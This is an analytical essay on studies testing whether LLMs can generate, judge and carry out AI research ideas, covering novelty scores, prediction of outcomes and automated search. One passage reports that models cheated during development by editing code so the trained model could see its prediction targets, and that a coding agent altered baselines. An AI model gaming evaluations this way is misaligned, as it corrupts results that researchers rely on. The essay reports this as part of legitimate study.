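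The fall in the AI ideas' novelty scores is the most surprising part of the result, because carrying out an idea does not change how original it is. The new review form counted papers published up to December 2024 as existing work, five months later than the original form, but the same cutoff applied to the human ideas, and their novelty score hardly changed. A finished paper has to explain exactly what the method does, which may help reviewers recognize a familiar technique under an unfamiliar name. Gupta and Pruthi's plagiarism study gives some reason to suspect this. Poor results may also have lowered reviewers' opinion of the rest of a project, including its novelty. Changes in effectiveness and novelty scores had a correlation of 0.43, which is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it.

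### Did the original scores predict the results?

They predicted very little. The correlation between an idea's scores before and after execution was close to zero in most cases.

| Score | AI ideas | Human ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

Si and colleagues highlight the negative correlation for excitement among AI ideas, which would mean that the most exciting proposals tended to disappoint most. But with only 24 ideas, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.40 in either direction to be significant, so this one could easily be due to chance. For the effectiveness of AI ideas, the data are also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54, and a correlation of 0.5 would make the original scores quite useful.

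We would also expect weak correlations because the 2024 reviewers disagreed so often. A larger panel might have predicted the outcomes better, but the 2024 study's panels were almost no help in choosing which of these ideas to carry out.

### Were the executed ideas typical?

Noisy starting scores are another problem. If the AI ideas in the execution study had received high scores partly by luck, new reviewers would probably have scored them lower even if nobody had run an experiment, an effect called regression to the mean. Si and colleagues do not compare the executed ideas with the full set, but the averages in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* allow that comparison. The table shows how far the AI ideas were ahead of the human ideas, with each idea counted once.

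| Score | Executed ideas, before | All 49 AI Ideas | All 49 AI Ideas + Human Rerank | Executed ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Excitement | 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.89 | −0.59 |
| Effectiveness | 1.17 | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.66 |
| Overall | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.56 |

Among the executed ideas, the AI ideas' initial lead over the human ideas was typical for novelty but unusually large for effectiveness. The effectiveness lead was 1.17 points, compared with roughly 0.4 in the full study, where it was not statistically significant. The executed AI ideas had initially scored about half a point higher on effectiveness than the average AI idea, and the executed human ideas about a quarter of a point lower than the average human idea.

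If all of this extra lead was luck, we should measure the change in effectiveness from the lead in the full study. The AI ideas would then have lost 1.04 or 1.13 points relative to the human ideas, depending on which AI group we use, instead of 1.83. Regression to the mean could therefore account for up to about 40% of the reported difference in effectiveness. With 43 projects, the rest would be borderline statistically significant. The same adjustment leaves a clear difference for excitement and barely changes the result for novelty. So the AI ideas probably did fall relative to the human ideas when researchers carried them out, but 1.83 points is likely an overestimate.

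Chance would rarely produce a difference this large. In a random draw of 19 human and 24 AI ideas from the full set, the effectiveness lead would typically differ from the full study's by about 0.27 points. Here it differed by at least 0.70, which should happen in roughly one draw in a hundred, or a few in a hundred after allowing for the fact that this was the most surprising of four scores. The mix of topics may have contributed, since bias and safety made up a third of the executed AI ideas but less than a fifth of the full set. People may also have been more likely to abandon some kinds of projects than others, which could have contributed too.

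Si and colleagues do not say how many of the executed AI ideas were the agent's own top choices and how many Si picked by hand. Before execution, these ideas averaged 5.78 for novelty and 5.38 overall, much closer to the reranked group that Si selected (5.78 and 5.32) than to AI Ideas, the agent's own choices (5.62 and 4.83). This hints that many were Si's picks, although a lucky draw from AI Ideas could look the same. If many were, the result is partly about proposals that looked promising to a human expert, and his selection did not prevent their scores from falling after execution.

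### Executors, dropouts and reviewers

Because ideas were assigned at random, participants could not choose the most promising proposals, and the authors could not give the human ideas to the best researchers. Participants also did not know the source of their idea, so they had no reason to work less hard on one because a machine had written it.

With 43 participants, however, randomization can still leave the groups different by chance. People with AI ideas spent an average of 94 hours on their projects, compared with 113 for those with human ideas, which might have made their projects weaker. But they also knew their topics slightly better (3.4 against 2.9 on a five-point scale) and had published more papers (a median of 11 against 5), which might have made their projects stronger. We can't simply correct for the difference in hours, because a researcher may have less to do when a method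 plainly does not work.

The 23 people who dropped out may have biased the results. Random assignment made the groups comparable when all 66 began, but the results come only from those who finished. Si and colleagues attribute the departures to personal reasons, except for one caused by an unworkable idea. Still, people whose experiments are going badly may be more likely to decide they no longer have time. If people gave up on weak AI ideas more often than on weak human ones, the true fall was larger than reported, and if the opposite happened, it was smaller.

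The reviewers and the review form also changed between the studies. An effectiveness score of 5 described a forecast in the first study and mixed results in the second, so a one-point change has no exact meaning. A stricter panel would lower both groups' scores without changing the difference between them. The comparison would be affected only if the new reviewers were stricter about the AI ideas in particular, and they did not know which those were. However, the acknowledgements name nine people who both wrote human ideas for the 2024 study and reviewed finished projects in the new one, and anyone assigned their own idea would have recognized it. Nine of 58 reviewers could not have produced the whole difference, since most of it comes from the fall in the AI ideas' scores.

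## What the findings imply for automating research

Both studies come up in the debate about whether AI systems could do research with little human help. The argument that they could is roughly as follows.

1. LLMs can produce research ideas as good as those of experts.
2. Machines can pick out the good ideas.
3. Machines can carry those ideas out.
4. The results help the machines produce better ideas.
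5. Research can therefore run largely without people, and it speeds up.

The ideation study is mostly evidence about whether LLMs produce good ideas, and the execution study is mostly evidence about whether anyone can recognize good ideas before trying them. Both tested a model from June 2024, so neither shows what later models can do.

Researchers who cite the studies draw different lessons from them. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* cites the 2024 result as evidence that LLMs have potential "as ideation tools". In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) cite both studies as evidence that LLM ideas often look convincing but do not work, and conclude that a system should test its ideas and learn from the results. *IdeaTaste* notes that the LLM ideas' early advantage narrowed after execution, and uses published papers as a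 steadier standard than expert ratings.

The optimistic reading is based on how good the proposals looked to reviewers. The pessimistic reading fits the evidence better, but it also applies to many of the human ideas.

### The range of ideas

An LLM's most obvious advantage over a researcher is that it can write thousands of ideas and discard all but the best. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) reports that repetition soon limited this advantage. A growing share of each new batch repeated earlier ideas, and the number of distinct ideas levelled off at about 200 out of 4,000, so generating more would have added almost no new ones.

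The choice of model may explain part of this repetition. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that LLMs derived from the scientists' own papers. Ordinary LLMs proposed very similar hypotheses, while reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, proposed more varied ones. All the models were less likely than the scientists to propose that something has no effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning model, so a newer agent might take longer to start repeating itself.

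Newer models still produce certain kinds of idea disproportionately often. In *Measuring the Gap*, 47.1% to 64.2% of LLM ideas, depending on the model, were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12.1% of human ideas. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it included several papers and an instruction to look for gaps across them.

*IdeaTaste* found that more than 90,000 LLM proposals matched the ideas in human papers from 2026 at only about 18% of the level at which those papers matched one another. Generating up to 17 times as many proposals did not close the gap. Expert reviewers who did not know the source gave their lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were generally not overlooked opportunities.

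*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) reports that AI ideas scored 21.3% lower on estimated impact than human papers that built on the same earlier work. This is weaker evidence because impact was estimated from the citations of similar papers, and among human papers these estimates had a correlation of only 0.155 with actual citations.

A narrow range of ideas limits how much a laboratory can gain by generating more of them. The range could still include a few excellent ideas, and Si, Yang and Hashimoto acknowledged that their study mostly measured typical ones.

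### Picking out the good ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto also tested whether LLM judges could separate the best-reviewed quarter of the ideas from the worst-reviewed quarter. The best judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time, while the reviewers agreed with one another 56.1% of the time. Four other judges scored between 43.3% and 51.7%. Judging by these percentages, the test probably used about 60 ideas, too few to distinguish any judge's score reliably from the 50% expected by chance. Even closer agreement would have been weak evidence that a judge could pick good ideas, because the reviewers' scores barely predicted how the ideas turned out.

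A judge that predicts experimental results would be more useful, and Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tried to build one in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They gave it two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules, and asked which would win on more benchmarks (standard tests). Each pair of ideas, along with the results, came from a conference paper that had compared them. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool that searched for related papers and summarized them. Every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended, and the search tool excluded papers published after that date.

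| Test | Pairs | Trained system | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published ideas | 1,585 | 77.0% | 51.9% for GPT-4.1 without the training |
| Published NLP ideas that experts also judged | 45 | 64.4% | 48.9% for experts |
| Projects from the execution study | 33 | 63.6% | None |

For the comparison with experts, five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and the majority's choice counted as the experts' answer. The system got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and the experts got 22. The gap is only seven pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 78%. The best expert on each topic reached 60.0%, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs, which inflates that figure.

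The result on all 1,585 pairs is much firmer. The system was about as accurate when the older idea won, which suggests it had not just learned to recognize a paper's own method and pick it because researchers rarely publish a new method that loses to older ones. Wen and colleagues also checked 289 other features that an LLM suggested, such as how specialized an idea was. Accuracy averaged 81.3% when a feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser. The system therefore seems to rely on some of these features, but it can often predict the result without them.

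The system's 63.6% accuracy on the execution study's projects is weaker evidence of predictive ability than it appears. Wen and colleagues used 35 of the projects, all then unpublished, and excluded ties. Each pair compared an idea with the baseline from its own project, so the system never had to choose between two of the study's ideas. It got 21 of 33 pairs right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. If 60% of the ideas had lost to their baselines, a system that always chose the baseline would have scored 60%.

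Even an accuracy of 64% would be valuable if it held up. A laboratory with 100 pairs of ideas and enough money to try one from each would choose the better idea about 64 times, instead of about 50 by guessing.

Bao and colleagues also found that training helped, though their judge predicted scientists' opinions instead of experimental results. The ratings of three LLMs without special training never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. A smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two biology hypotheses a scientist would find more novel. But the scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own, and a judge trained to predict their choices might learn that preference.

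Models did much worse at predicting which research experts would consider worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored LLM-written proposals, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher confidently and clearly preferred one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 predicted the preference 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance, and no other model reliably beat chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%. One problem was that the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

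These scores measure agreement with researchers' preferences, and nobody carried out the proposals to see who was right. The researchers initially had about six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either they or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time.

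Models are better at choosing experiments once someone has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research problems and had a separate coding agent run the experiments they chose. The best human attempt used an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Opus 5.5, needed to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Research taste may therefore consist of several abilities, and models seem to have gained some of them much sooner than others.

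### Carrying ideas out and learning from the results

In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto also tried to automate the experiments. Their coding agent started from a template and filled in the datasets, baseline, new method and scoring. Its programs ran, but it often skipped or changed steps in the baseline or the new method, and sometimes defined the score incorrectly. One method could therefore appear better because the agent had implemented the other incorrectly.

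By January 2026, Si and colleagues had a system that could test hundreds of ideas, and they gave it two problems. The post-training task was to improve a small model's mathematics with further training, starting from GRPO, a method that rewards correct answers. The pre-training task was to train a small language model from scratch to a set level of accuracy as quickly as possible. For each idea, an LLM changed the training code, and other software ran the experiment. In the pre-training task, about 90% or more of the ideas from two Claude models produced a valid score.

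The models also cheated several times during early development by changing the code so that the model being trained could see the words it was supposed to predict. In response, Si and colleagues restricted how the system could change the evaluation.

The search begins with a batch of 50 or 80 ideas, depending on the task, and the system tests them all. For half of the next batch, it shows the LLM earlier ideas that beat the baseline and prompts it for variants that combine their strengths. For the other half, it shows the LLM a random selection of earlier ideas and prompts it for something completely different. It tests the new batch, records the results and repeats the process. Over the ten rounds, it gradually shifts from exploring new ideas to improving successful ones.

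| | Post-training: accuracy (higher is better) | Pre-training: time (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best result of the search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The 68.8% came from the best student in a Stanford graduate course, where students had the same assignment and training time limit. The search beat it by removing two parts of GRPO and carefully tuning the settings, which is good engineering but hardly a new research direction. In the pre-training task, the search cut the time by almost half, but the record on a public leaderboard was more than nine times faster than the search's result.

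Over three rounds with GPT-5, searching with feedback from results produced better ideas than generating the same number without it. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon stopped improving, and only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on.

Most of the ideas were still poor. In the post-training task, ideas that required new code, and not just different settings, averaged between 44.5% and 46.5% accuracy, depending on the model, which is below the 48.0% baseline. But if automated testing is cheap, it matters much less whether a model's typical idea is as good as an expert's, because a system can test many ideas to find one that works. If only one idea in 50 works, each success would cost about $135,000 at the execution study's price of about $2,700 per project, but $1,000 if an automated test cost $20.

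Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to produce more ideas like those that scored well. In the post-training task, an idea's reward was the accuracy it achieved, or zero if the code failed. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round did not steadily improve.

This can happen because reinforcement learning rewards reliability. Suppose a simple idea always scores 0.5, while an ambitious one scores 0.7 when it runs but fails 60% of the time. The ambitious idea averages only 0.28, so training favours the simple one, even though a researcher needs the ambitious idea to work only once. In the pre-training task, the model increasingly proposed two simple changes, swapping a standard component for a similar one and averaging several saved versions of a model. Together they grew from 51 to 119 of the 128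 ideas in a batch. The model also reasoned more briefly as training went on, perhaps because ideas that followed long reasoning failed more often.

Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning changes also work on larger models or other data. They also did not assess originality, although several ideas closely resembled papers from the previous three months. The models had proposed these ideas without searching the literature, which suggests that models can reach ideas researchers consider worth publishing, even if those ideas are not new.

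In both tasks, the system also had a clear score to improve. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving. Some questions are also hard to turn into a score, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

### Whether research as a whole speeds up

Better-designed experiments could speed up research, because a laboratory would need less computing power to reach the same result. Sherburn estimates that the leading models' advantage on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the models' final scores on the same problems show no such acceleration, so the estimate depends heavily on the measure used.

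Faster research would not by itself show that a model's ideas are good. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas a month and 10 of them work. If AI agents write the code fast enough to test 200, about 20 will work, even if people still think of every idea. More computing power can have the same effect. Conversely, a laboratory could get excellent ideas from an LLM and barely speed up because it lacks the computers to test them.

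*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) concludes that AI cannot yet automate AI research, based on early evidence from the InnovationEval benchmark. Owen wrote it for Epoch AI, the research organization behind the benchmark, which tracks AI progress.
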